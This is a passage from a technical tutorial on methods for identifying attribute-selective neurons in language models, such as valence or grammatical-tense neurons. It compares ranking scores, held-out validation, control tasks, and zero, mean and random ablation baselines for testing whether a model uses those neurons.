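The absolute value is important because a neuron can track a concept by switching off whenever the concept appears. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for a single concept without the absolute value, which is the mean activation on words that belong to the concept minus the mean on all other words. This version puts such a neuron at the bottom of the ranking.

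Probeless favours neurons with large activations. A neuron that averages 10 on pleasant inputs and 9 on unpleasant ones scores 1, more than the example neuron's 0.65, even if its activation typically varies by 5 either way within each class. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation within classes corrects this and gives a measure called d′. Probeless also needs classes, so ratings from 1 to 9 have to be split into "high" and "low", which removes the difference between a mildly pleasant emotion and a very pleasant one.

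### Weights of a linear probe

Probeless scores each neuron separately, whereas a linear probe uses all of them at once. Fahim Dalvi and colleagues, in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations and ranked neurons by the size of their weights. For pleasant and unpleasant inputs, the classifier computes

P(pleasant) = σ(θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + b)

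where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights θ that minimise

L = −Σ log P(correct class) + λ₁ Σ |θₙ| + λ₂ Σ θₙ²

and neuron n's score is |θₙ|. The last two terms penalise large weights. The λ₁ term, called the lasso, pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a few neurons that predict the property well. The λ₂ term, called ridge, spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons. Dalvi and colleagues used both together, a combination called the elastic net, because they expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups.

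The lasso and ridge penalties affect the ranking differently. Suppose ten neurons always have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The lasso penalty is the same however the weight is divided, so the classifier may put all of it on one neuron and none on the other nine. Ridge divides the weight evenly, giving each neuron 0.1, so a less informative neuron with no duplicates can outrank all ten.

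A neuron can even get a large weight without responding to the attribute. Suppose one neuron's activation equals valence plus sentence length, and another's equals sentence length alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves valence, so the probe gives both neurons large weights, although the second doesn't respond to valence. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that rankings by weight are less robust for such reasons. They also mention variance, because weights are comparable only if the researcher standardises the activations first, as with rating scales in a regression.

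### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead judged a set of neurons by how well a probe could predict the attribute from that set alone. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so their method greedily picks the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to the first, and so on. Even this would be too slow with a probe that needs retraining for every set. Choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT, an older language model, would take around 38,400 training runs.

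Their solution was to describe the activations in each class v by a multivariate normal distribution with mean μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a class from the activations a:

p(v | a) ∝ p(v) · N(a | μᵥ, Σᵥ)

where p(v) is how common the class is. To get the probe for a smaller set of neurons, one only has to delete the other neurons' entries from μᵥ and Σᵥ, so a single fit covers every set. At each step, the method adds the neuron that most increases the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log p(correct class | a) over inputs that played no part in the fit.

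The Gaussian probe fits a separate variance for each class, so it can find neurons that a linear probe misses. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.5 in both classes, but stays close to 0.5 in one and varies between 0 and 1 in the other. A linear probe's single cut-off can't separate the classes, but the Gaussian probe can use two, one on each side of 0.5.

Across 36 languages, 35 of the 768 neurons were enough on average to capture a reasonable amount of information about grammatical attributes such as tense and number. But greedy selection does not list every neuron that responds to an attribute, because a neuron that duplicates one already chosen adds no new information and ranks low. If a researcher then ablates the top-ranked neurons, the duplicates remain and may compensate for the loss.

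The method is also inaccurate for neurons whose activations do not follow a bell curve. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), the Gaussian probe was accurate with few neurons, but its estimate of the information they carried sometimes fell when another neuron was added. Adding a neuron cannot remove information, so the fall must come from the probe.

### Average precision and its chance level

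The "finding experts" method of Suau and colleagues treats each neuron as a classifier in its own right. It sorts all the sentences from the highest activation to the lowest and checks whether those that contain the concept come first. At each positive sentence, precision is the share of positives among all the sentences down to that point. Average precision is the mean of these values:

AP = (1/P) Σ (positives among the top k) / k

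where P is the number of positive sentences and the sum runs over the ranks k at which they appear. If two of five sentences are positive and they rank first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and AP is 0.83. A perfect neuron scores 1. Suau and colleagues call neurons with a high enough AP *expert units*.

AP depends on the order of a neuron's activations but not their size. It also depends on the share of sentences that are positive. If a neuron's activations are unrelated to the concept, the positives are scattered at random through the ranking, and their expected share among the top k is the same as in the whole set. Chance AP is therefore the share of positive sentences, apart from a tiny correction for small samples.

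Fedzechkina and colleagues used 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, so chance AP in their study is 400/1,400, or 0.29. It would be 0.5 if half the sentences were positive. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and correctly described the lowest as above chance. A neuron with an AP of 0.4 is also above chance, and so positively associated with the concept, but the 0.5 threshold excludes it. This contradicts their suggestion that an AP above or below 0.5 shows whether a neuron is positively or negatively associated with the concept.

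The chance level depends on the proportion of positives. Fedzechkina and colleagues' pilot study combined 100 to 500 positives with 1,000 or 2,000 negatives, so chance ranged from 0.05 to 0.33. Suau and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 sentences of each kind, depending on what was available. In principle, chance could be as low as 0.09 for one concept and as high as 0.91 for another, so an AP of 0.95 would be far above chance for the first but only slightly above it for the second. Using the same proportion of positives for every concept avoids this problem.

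AP also misses neurons that activate less when a concept is present. With 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, a neuron whose activation is lower on every positive sentence than on any negative one has an AP of 0.16, below that of a neuron whose activation is unrelated to the concept. To find such neurons, the researcher has to repeat the ranking with the signs of the activations reversed.

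Fan and colleagues describe a related score, intersection over union. A neuron counts as active on a word when its activation exceeds a threshold δ. The score is the number of words that both activate the neuron and belong to the concept, divided by the number that do either. Its baseline is similar, because a neuron that is active on every word gets a score equal to the share of words that belong to the concept.

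### Entropy of activation across classes

Some attributes are sets of classes with no natural order, such as the language of a text. For these, researchers often measure whether a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few classes. For emotions, let Pₑ be the share of tokens in texts of emotion e on which the activation is above zero. Dividing each Pₑ by their total gives shares pₑ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

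H = −Σ pₑ log pₑ

The entropy H is lower for more selective neurons. With four emotions, it is 0 if the neuron is active for only one of them and log 4 (1.39) if it is equally active for all four.

Ranking neurons by low entropy across individual emotions puts neurons that track a shared attribute below neurons that respond to a single emotion. A perfect valence neuron that is equally active for joy and calm, and never active for fear or sadness, has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. A neuron that is active only for joy has an entropy of 0, so it ranks higher. To find valence neurons by entropy, a researcher has to use "pleasant" and "unpleasant" as the classes.

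Entropy also doesn't measure how often a neuron is active. A neuron that responds to 2% of joyful tokens and to nothing else has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible. Basirat and colleagues therefore discarded neurons that were rarely active. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) first collects a pool of low-entropy neurons, up to five times the final number, and then keeps the ones most often active for each emotion.

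The strength of the activation does not count either. The example neuron's activations (0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2) are all above zero. If every token of each emotion gave those values, the neuron would count as always active for all four emotions and would have the highest possible entropy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the whole distribution of activations in two classes k and k′ by the area they share:

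overlap = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both classes and 0 if its activations in one class never occur in the other. It also accounts for negative activations, which are common in current models because the curve f often dips slightly below zero.

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared entropy with two other scores based on Pₑ. The first is the absolute difference between Pₑ and the neuron's average over all emotions. The second, the margin, is the highest Pₑ minus the second highest. Both identified neurons with emotion-specific effects better than entropy did. But for a neuron that is active on 80% of the tokens for joy and calm and on none for fear and sadness, the first score is 0.4 for every emotion, while the margin is 0. Like entropy,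 the margin ranks a neuron lower if it responds to something that two emotions share.

### RSA on a single neuron

Representational similarity analysis can use the ratings themselves, without turning them into classes. For each attribute, Li and colleagues ranked neurons by the tau between the neuron's dissimilarity matrix and the attribute's. For the example neuron and valence, the two sets of differences are:

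| Pair | Valence difference | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Joy–calm | 1 | 0.2 |
| Joy–fear | 6 | 0.8 |
| Joy–sadness | 6 | 0.7 |
| Calm–fear | 5 | 0.6 |
| Calm–sadness | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fear–sadness | 0 | 0.1 |

Of the 15 comparisons between pairs, 13 agree, none disagree and two are ties on valence, so

tau-a = 13 / 15 = 0.87

The matrix ignores the direction of each difference, so reversing the neuron's sign leaves tau-a at 0.87. The ranking therefore mixes neurons that rise with pleasantness and neurons that fall with it. This does not matter if the researcher sets them all to zero, but making a model's output more pleasant requires knowing which neurons to turn up and which to turn down. The sign of an ordinary correlation between activations and ratings shows the direction. For the example neuron, the correlation is 0.99, and it becomes −0.99 when the neuron's sign is reversed.

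For the same reason, a negative tau means that emotions far apart on the attribute tend to have similar activations, not that activation falls as the attribute rises. The example neuron shows this pattern for arousal, with a tau-a of −0.33. Because this pattern is not a way of tracking the attribute, Li and colleagues' one-tailed test for positive values suits the method.

Tau would also be the same if all of a neuron's activations were a thousand times smaller, so a neuron that barely affects later layers can rank first. Probeless has the opposite bias, favoring neurons with large activations.

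Li and colleagues tested 36,864 neurons against 14 attributes, more than 500,000 comparisons, and corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. They did not use bootstrapping because it would have taken too much computation. If their test treated the 351 pairs of emotions as independent, it would inflate the number of significant neurons but not change their ranking by tau.

### Neurons that peak at middle values

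Most of these scores assume that a neuron's activation is highest at one end of the attribute. Suppose instead that a neuron responds most to emotions of middling pleasantness:

| Valence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Valence completely determines this neuron's activation, but the correlation between them is exactly 0 because the rise in activation at low valence cancels the fall at high valence. The difference between class means is also 0, since activation averages 0.4 for both the two lowest and the two highest valence values. Single-neuron RSA also misses the relationship. The emotions at 1 and 9 are furthest apart in valence but have the same activation, and tau-a is −0.04. Even the Gaussian probe cannot distinguish "high" from "low" valence, because the two classes have identical activations.

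One solution is to add a middle class, which raises the Probeless score from 0 to 1. Another is to fit a curve:

a = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

A negative β₂ indicates a peak if the top of the curve is inside the range of x. The curve a = 0.9 − 0.05(x − 5)² fits the neuron in the table perfectly. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with number, they found only neurons whose response rose or fell steadily. When they used a quadratic fit and evaluated it on held-out numbers, they found neurons with a peak, which the linear ranking had missed, in all 17 models they tested.

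Average precision has a similar weakness, because it is high only when positive sentences rank near the top. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts can produce distinct, roughly bell-shaped ranges of activation in the same neuron. A concept whose range lies in the middle would get a low average precision even if no other concept shared that range.

### Choosing a method and a cut-off

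Having few inputs rules out some methods. Fan and colleagues dropped concepts with fewer than 200 examples because their probes would not train reliably. A researcher with one activation per neuron for each of 27 emotions cannot sensibly fit a probe to thousands of neurons. Correlation, a quadratic fit and single-neuron RSA all work with so few inputs. Correlation is the most direct of the three for a single rated attribute, and its sign shows whether activation rises or falls with the attribute. RSA makes more sense if the attribute has several dimensions, or if the researcher wants to use the same measure for neurons and human judgements.

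With hundreds of sentences per class, the choice of ranking method depends on what the ranking is for. Greedy selection is suited to finding the smallest set of neurons from which an attribute can be read. Scoring each neuron separately is better for ablation, because duplicates then rank together and the researcher can remove them all. Antverg and Belinkov also found that Probeless tended to select neurons the model used more than either kind of probe did.

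Researchers have kept very different numbers of neurons:

| Study | Neurons kept | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,500 to 6,000 per attribute | 4% to 16% |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | About 35 per attribute | 5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A fixed share per emotion | 0.5% |
| Suau and colleagues, RoBERTa-large, AP of at least 0.95 | Median of 7 per concept | 0.003% |

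A threshold on the score keeps only neurons that reach a set standard, but the number of neurons kept varies between attributes. This makes model weights harder to compare, because ablating 5,000 neurons will usually do more damage than ablating 50. Subtracting the loss caused by ablating an equal number of random neurons corrects only for the damage that ablating any neurons would cause. A threshold can also leave an attribute with no neurons at all. When Basirat and colleagues tested a Persian model on text in other languages, their entropy threshold assigned no neurons to English, French, German or Turkish, although a probe could recover some information about all four. The information was probably spread over neurons that were not selective enough to qualify.

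Selecting a fixed number of neurons per attribute makes the ablations comparable, but it includes weak neurons if few strong ones exist. It can also force the lists to overlap. Li and colleagues selected 3,000 neurons for each of 14 attributes, which filled 42,000 places from only 36,864 neurons. Larger sets are also less specific. As Zhao and colleagues ablated more neurons for one emotion, the model got worse at recognising both that emotion and others. They chose 0.5% as a compromise.

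Whichever rule a researcher uses, the lowest-ranked neuron on the list should score higher than the best neurons do when the ratings are shuffled. With tens of thousands of neurons, some will score well by luck, so the theoretical chance level of 0.29 for average precision is too low a threshold.

The top-ranked neurons' scores are also partly due to chance, so they tend to fall on new inputs. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the d′ of the neurons most selective for a concept fell from about 6 on the inputs used to choose them to about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, d′ on new inputs was lower than for made-up concepts.

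Zhao and colleagues found that ranking neurons with a small number of examples per emotion gave ablation effects comparable to those from hundreds. It is harder to choose how many top-ranked neurons to select from the activations alone, so Li and colleagues repeated their ablations with seven different numbers of neurons. A result is more trustworthy if it holds for most of these numbers than if it holds for only one.

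## Checking that selected neurons carry the attribute and that the model uses them

Ranking neurons by valence always puts some at the top, even if the model has learned nothing about pleasantness. Testing on held-out items and comparing with random labels help show whether those neurons rank highest only by chance. To find out whether the model uses them, researchers have to change their activations and see what happens to the output.

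### Scoring neurons on new items

The top neurons tend to score lower on new inputs because choosing the highest scores favours neurons whose noise happened to fit the ratings. If the researcher reports scores on the same items used to choose the neurons, some of the apparent selectivity will be this noise.

Neuroscientists call this double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using brain scans of people who judged either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, whose activity differed between conditions, before splitting the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the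 scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object.

Even a lenient selection rule can inflate test accuracy if it is applied to the full data. In *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) simulated 160 samples, each with 20,000 random features, in two classes. They kept the features whose class means differed by more than 0.10, a threshold that about half of all features would pass by chance. Selecting features on the full data gave a test accuracy of 91%, compared with 45% to 56% when the selection used only the training data. Their simulation had 125 features per sample, whereas a study of 27 emotions and 36,864 neurons has 1,365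 neurons per emotion, so chance matches are an even greater risk.

Double dipping also distorts comparisons between conditions in neurons that really do respond. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. When they chose voxels by the difference between A and D, the region looked more active in A than in B, and this false difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs. Similarly, neurons chosen because they separate joy from sadness will tend to look more responsive to joy than to calm, even if they respond equally to both.

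Holding out whole emotions, such as relief and pride, is a better test of whether a neuron follows valence than holding out sentences about emotions already used to select it. New sentences about joy and gratitude can show that a neuron's response survives a change of wording, but a neuron that responds only to those two emotions would also pass. With 27 emotions, a researcher could select neurons on 24, score them on the other three, and repeat this nine times so that every emotion is held out once. Each round may select different neurons, so the average score describes the selection method and not one fixed list of neurons.

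*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports a similar check on image networks. Selectivity for faces or scenes carried over to new images in trained networks, but not in an untrained network, where some units had at first seemed selective.

### An audit of 17 models

Wu and colleagues used held-out scoring as one of several controls on four supposed parallels between language models and brains. They tested 17 models from five families, with between 0.6 billion and 72 billion parameters. They report the fall in single-neuron d′ from about 6 to about 2 for one model, which they describe as representative. If activations follow a bell curve and the cut-off is halfway between the two class means, a d′ of 6 corresponds to sorting 99.9% of inputs correctly and a d′ of 2 to sorting 84%. The neurons were therefore still informative on average,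 but much less accurate than they had first seemed.

Testing neurons on new items cannot correct for a ranking method that misses some kinds of neuron. Ranking by linear correlation missed neurons that peak at middle values, yet in all 17 models the top neuron it selected for number still correlated with number at 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out numbers. Under the quadratic ranking, neurons that peak at middle values made up from none of the top 30 in several models to 43% in Llama-3.1-70B.

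The results of Wu and colleagues' test of language neurons depended even more on how the neurons were ranked. They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much the model's prediction error would change if the neuron's activation changed. They then set the top neurons for Chinese or English to zero and measured the error on new sentences in both languages. Zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the error significantly more on Chinese sentences than on English ones in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons raised it significantly more on English sentences in only five. All the models therefore seemed to have neurons dedicated to Chinese, but most did not seem to have neurons dedicated to English.

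Wu and colleagues repeated the test in nine models, ranking neurons by how much their activation differed between the languages. The effect was now significant in seven models for Chinese and in seven for English. They say the asymmetry flipped, but by these counts it disappeared. A claim about how models store the two languages therefore depended on how the researchers ranked neurons. They conclude only that some language-specific structure can be located in most models. The test set had only 12 sentences per language.

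The other two parts of the audit did not depend on ranking neurons. Linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of held-out cities in every model, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68, and failed when the researchers shuffled the coordinates. To test steering, Wu and colleagues added a direction for a concept such as Paris to the model's activations and measured how much more likely words related to Paris became. Steering worked at every model size, and its effect showed no significant trend with size after they put the steering strengths on a common scale and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts. Before these changes, the effect had seemed to grow with model size, but the same nominal strength ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation vector's length, depending on the model.

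Steering with only the neuron most selective for a concept, by forcing it to a fixed value, made the text worse without introducing the concept. Steering with a direction that combined many neurons did introduce it.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can score well on new sentences by memorising words. If "joy" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a flexible probe can learn to recognise that word and recall its label, even if the activations contain nothing that pleasant words share. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising, word by word. The probe's selectivity is then

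selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes that predicted parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

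The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

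*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, because they always give a word like "calm" the same label, although in English it can be a noun, a verb or an adjective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read activations from a model with random weights, so it depends on how easily the activations allow words to be told apart as well as on the probe. Selectivity is therefore easier to interpret when comparing two probes on the same layer than when comparing layers or models.

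Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, adapted the idea to human ratings. They collected 58 measures of words, including valence, arousal, concreteness and frequency, and trained a linear probe to predict each one from every layer of ten models. As a control, they shuffled the values among the words and trained the probes again. They defined selectivity as the R² for the real values minus the R² for the shuffled ones, both measured on words left out of training.

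This subtraction has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's. Each word had only one vector and one value per measure, so a probe could not do well on test words by memorising training words. The shuffled R² was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, because the probe fitted noise and then predicted new words less accurately than the plain average. Subtracting a negative number raises the score. A probe with a real R² of 0.40 and a shuffled R² of −0.30 gets a selectivity of 0.70, while a probe that overfits less, with 0.45 and −0.05, gets only 0.50. Because the measure can give higher scores to probes that overfit more, the raw R² on new words is a safer guide.

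Tikhomirova and Wulff report both selectivity and raw R², and for some models the choice of measure affects which layer looks best. They tested five encoders, which read a whole text at once, and five decoders, which predict text from left to right. In the encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 7% of cases by selectivity but in 30% by raw R². In the decoders, the figure was below 1% on both measures, so a search for valence neurons in the last layers of a decoder would probably miss the best ones. Presenting a word in a sentence rather than alone raised the median selectivity by 0.112, and the improvement held for every measure.

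The equivalent control for a ranking of single neurons is to repeat the entire selection with shuffled ratings and score the chosen neurons on held-out concepts.

### Encoded information and used information

A neuron can pass all these checks and still have no effect on the output. Earlier researchers had shown that whole layers can encode information the model doesn't use, and Antverg and Belinkov extended this distinction to individual neurons. They studied a multilingual version of BERT and treated each of the 768 entries in a word's vector as a neuron. The attributes were grammatical, such as tense, gender and number. The study covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers, since not every language has every attribute.

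For each combination, they ranked the neurons with a linear probe, the Gaussian probe and Probeless, which uses the difference between class means. They added the reverse of each ranking, which puts the supposedly worst neurons first, and a random order, for seven rankings in total. They then trained both kinds of probe on the top neurons of each ranking and compared their accuracy. Earlier studies had usually tested a ranking with the same probe that produced it, which makes it impossible to tell whether a good result comes from the ranking or the probe.

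In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat the random order and the random order beat the reversed rankings, as expected. In the rest, a bad ranking could beat a good one if it was paired with the better probe. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, given random neurons or those at the bottom of a ranking, was more accurate than the linear probe given the neurons it ranked highest. The Gaussian probe memorised more in control tasks, which may explain this. In other cases, the Gaussian probe failed because the activations did not follow a bell curve, and the linear probe beat it even when using a reversed ranking.

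With the probe held constant, each ranking's top neurons usually gave higher accuracy than random ones. Probeless's choices were also somewhat consistent across languages. Its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and its top 100 in French had 70 in common, while two random selections of 100 would share about 13.

To test whether the model uses the selected neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed their activations in English, Spanish and French and looked at which word the model then predicted. They first set the selected neurons to zero. In most combinations, they could remove 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced punctuation or common words such as "and", and the reversed rankings sometimes worked better than the proper ones. Removing neurons may often have had no effect because they did not hide the original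 word from the model, so the remaining neurons may have been enough to reproduce it.

They then tried what they call translation, which moves the activations towards another value of the attribute. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, they changed each selected activation h to

h′ = h + α (mean for feminine words − mean for masculine words)

where α fell from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. A successful change leaves the word the same but alters its grammar, for example turning "makes" into "made" when the attribute is tense. If the model predicts "prepared" instead, the intervention has damaged something else as well.

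For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons caused errors on 49% of words, and 37% of all words had the intended kind of error. Setting the same neurons to zero caused errors on only 1% of words, and none were of the intended kind. Probeless did best in most comparisons. For Spanish number in the last layer, it produced intended errors on 40% of words with 80 neurons, while the linear ranking reached 23% with 150 neurons and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. For English tense, the linear ranking reached slightly higher rates than Probeless but used about twice as many neurons.

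Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is better at finding neurons the model uses, although the Gaussian ranking did better with small sets of neurons in the probing tests. But the comparison favors Probeless, because translation shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between class means, the same quantity Probeless ranks by. For an attribute with two values, the top 50 Probeless neurons therefore receive the largest total shift of any 50 neurons, which may explain some of the extra errors. The experiment still shows that neurons from which a probe can predict an attribute well aren't necessarily the ones that change the output most.

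### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation is simpler than translation because it needs no target value, but the researcher still has to choose what replaces the activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over a reference set. Both stop the neuron from distinguishing one emotion from another, but they pass different values to later layers.

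A neuron has activations of 0.9 for joy, 0.7 for calm, 0.1 for fear and 0.2 for sadness. Zero is close to its usual value for fear, so zero ablation gives later layers a value typical of unpleasant emotions, whatever the actual emotion. The model might still recognise fear and sadness but fail on joy and calm. Replacing the activation with the mean, 0.475, favours neither group. If all four activations were higher by 5, zero would be far outside the neuron's normal range, and the damage could come from the unusual input to later layers instead of the lost information about valence.

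How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 pairs of sentences to select the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule, and another 500 to measure the damage from removing them. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

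*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation in reward models, which score the answers of other models. If the two methods rank the attributes differently, neither ranking is a sound basis for comparison with people.

A third method replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a matched input that has a different answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs of nearly identical problems. In one pair, the first story has someone taking credit for another person's work, which should provoke anger, and the second has someone helping with a flat tyre, which should produce gratitude. Replacing the neuron's activation in the first story with its activation in the second supplies evidence for the wrong answer, much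 as translation does. They got similar results with zero and mean ablation.

### Random neurons and unrelated abilities

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but removing random units lowered it by 5.82%. About three-quarters of the drop therefore did not depend on how the researchers chose the units.

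The random neurons should resemble the selected ones in everything except their response to the attribute. They should match in both number and distribution across layers, because damage in one layer may affect the output more than damage in another. If 60% of the valence neurons are in the middle layers, 60% of the random neurons should be there too. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studies "keystone" neurons, a small set whose removal makes a model collapse. It tests several stricter comparisons, including random neurons from the same layer and type of component, and neurons with unusually large weights.

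Keystone neurons are a particular risk in studies of attributes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero only after nearly 10% of all neurons were removed at random. If a list of valence neurons happened to include a few keystone neurons, removing the listed neurons could damage the model far more than removing almost any random set. Valence would then seem vital to the model, even though removing those neurons would also ruin its arithmetic.

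Testing abilities that should not need the attribute can expose such cases. Han and colleagues did this across 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated every neuron's influence on the answer and selected the most influential 0.1%. They removed these neurons and tested the model on each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

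| Neurons removed | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Social reasoning, which includes inferring emotions, showed the smallest loss in its own domain. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so large effects are less surprising than they would be for neurons chosen because they follow a rating.

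Removing attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, can cause the same kind of specific damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on mathematical word problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by about 1% with either method. Removing five random heads lowered performance on the word problems by about 6%.

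For attributes, the best comparison is often within the same task. A model without its valence neurons should start to confuse joy with fear, which differ greatly in valence but hardly in arousal. It should still distinguish fear from sadness, which have the same valence. If it confuses both pairs equally, the neurons probably carried more general information about emotion.

### Why the effect rises and then falls

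Removing a handful of valence neurons may do nothing while their duplicates remain. As the researcher removes more, the duplicates go too and accuracy falls faster than it does with random neurons. Eventually the random removals also cripple the model, and the gap closes. These invented figures describe a task with two equally common answers, where guessing gives 50%:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy without valence neurons | Accuracy without random neurons | Gap |
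|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 500 | 79% | 80% | 1 |
| 4,000 | 62% | 75% | 13 |
| 12,000 | 50% | 54% | 4 |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap must be zero when no neurons are removed and when all of them are, because the two models are identical in both cases. If removing valence neurons does more damage than removing random ones at any point in between, the gap must rise and later fall.

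The gap between accuracy without the random neurons and accuracy without the valence neurons can shrink well before every neuron has been removed, for two reasons. First, once accuracy without the valence neurons has fallen to the level of guessing, further removals can only lower accuracy without the random neurons. Second, if the researcher draws the random neurons from the whole model, the two sets overlap more as they grow. With 36,864 neurons, a random set of 1,500 contains about 61 of the top 1,500 valence neurons (4%), and a random set of 6,000 contains about 977 of the top 6,000 (16%). Drawing the random neurons only from outside the top valence neurons avoids the overlap.

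Li and colleagues found a rise and fall of this kind in the correlation between the model's weights and the human ones, and suggested that floor and ceiling effects caused it. Because the result depends on how many neurons the researcher removes, choosing the number that gives the largest effect is another form of double dipping. The researcher can avoid this by using one set of texts to choose the number and another to measure the damage, or by reporting the results for every number tried.

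### The model weight

With matched random neurons as the baseline, an attribute's model weight is

model weight = (A₀ − A_attribute) − (A₀ − A_random)

Here A₀ is the accuracy of the intact model, A_attribute is the accuracy without the attribute's neurons, and A_random is the average accuracy after removing each of many random sets of neurons. A₀ cancels out, so the weight is A_random − A_attribute. The intact accuracy is still worth reporting, because a model that starts at 55% on a task where guessing gives 50% can drop only 5 points before reaching chance.

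Suppose an intact model recognises emotions with 80% accuracy, and a researcher removes 1,000 neurons for each of two attributes:

| Attribute | Accuracy without its neurons | Loss | Loss from matched random neurons | Model weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 68% | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Arousal | 73% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The raw losses overstate the importance of arousal, making it look more than half as important as valence. Removing any 1,000 neurons from the layers that contain the arousal neurons lowers accuracy by 6 points, so only 1 point of the loss is specific to the arousal neurons. If removing each of 20 random sets from those layers leaves accuracies between 71% and 77%, the 73% for arousal is well within that range, and even the 1-point difference may be noise. An attribute's weight is convincing only if removing its neurons lowers accuracy more than removing almost any of the random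 sets does.

An attribute's weight in a model depends on the task. Arousal neurons might contribute little to separating joy from sadness but a lot to separating joy from calm, so the mix of emotions in the test affects the result.

Correlated attributes cause the same problem here as in one-at-a-time RSA. Most of the neurons selected for how much people would like to feel each emotion would also be on the valence list, so removing either list would do similar damage. Both attributes would get a high weight, even if the model used only one. A researcher can instead remove just the neurons that are on only one of the lists, if there are enough of them to have a measurable effect.

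## Comparing the model's attribute weights with the human ones

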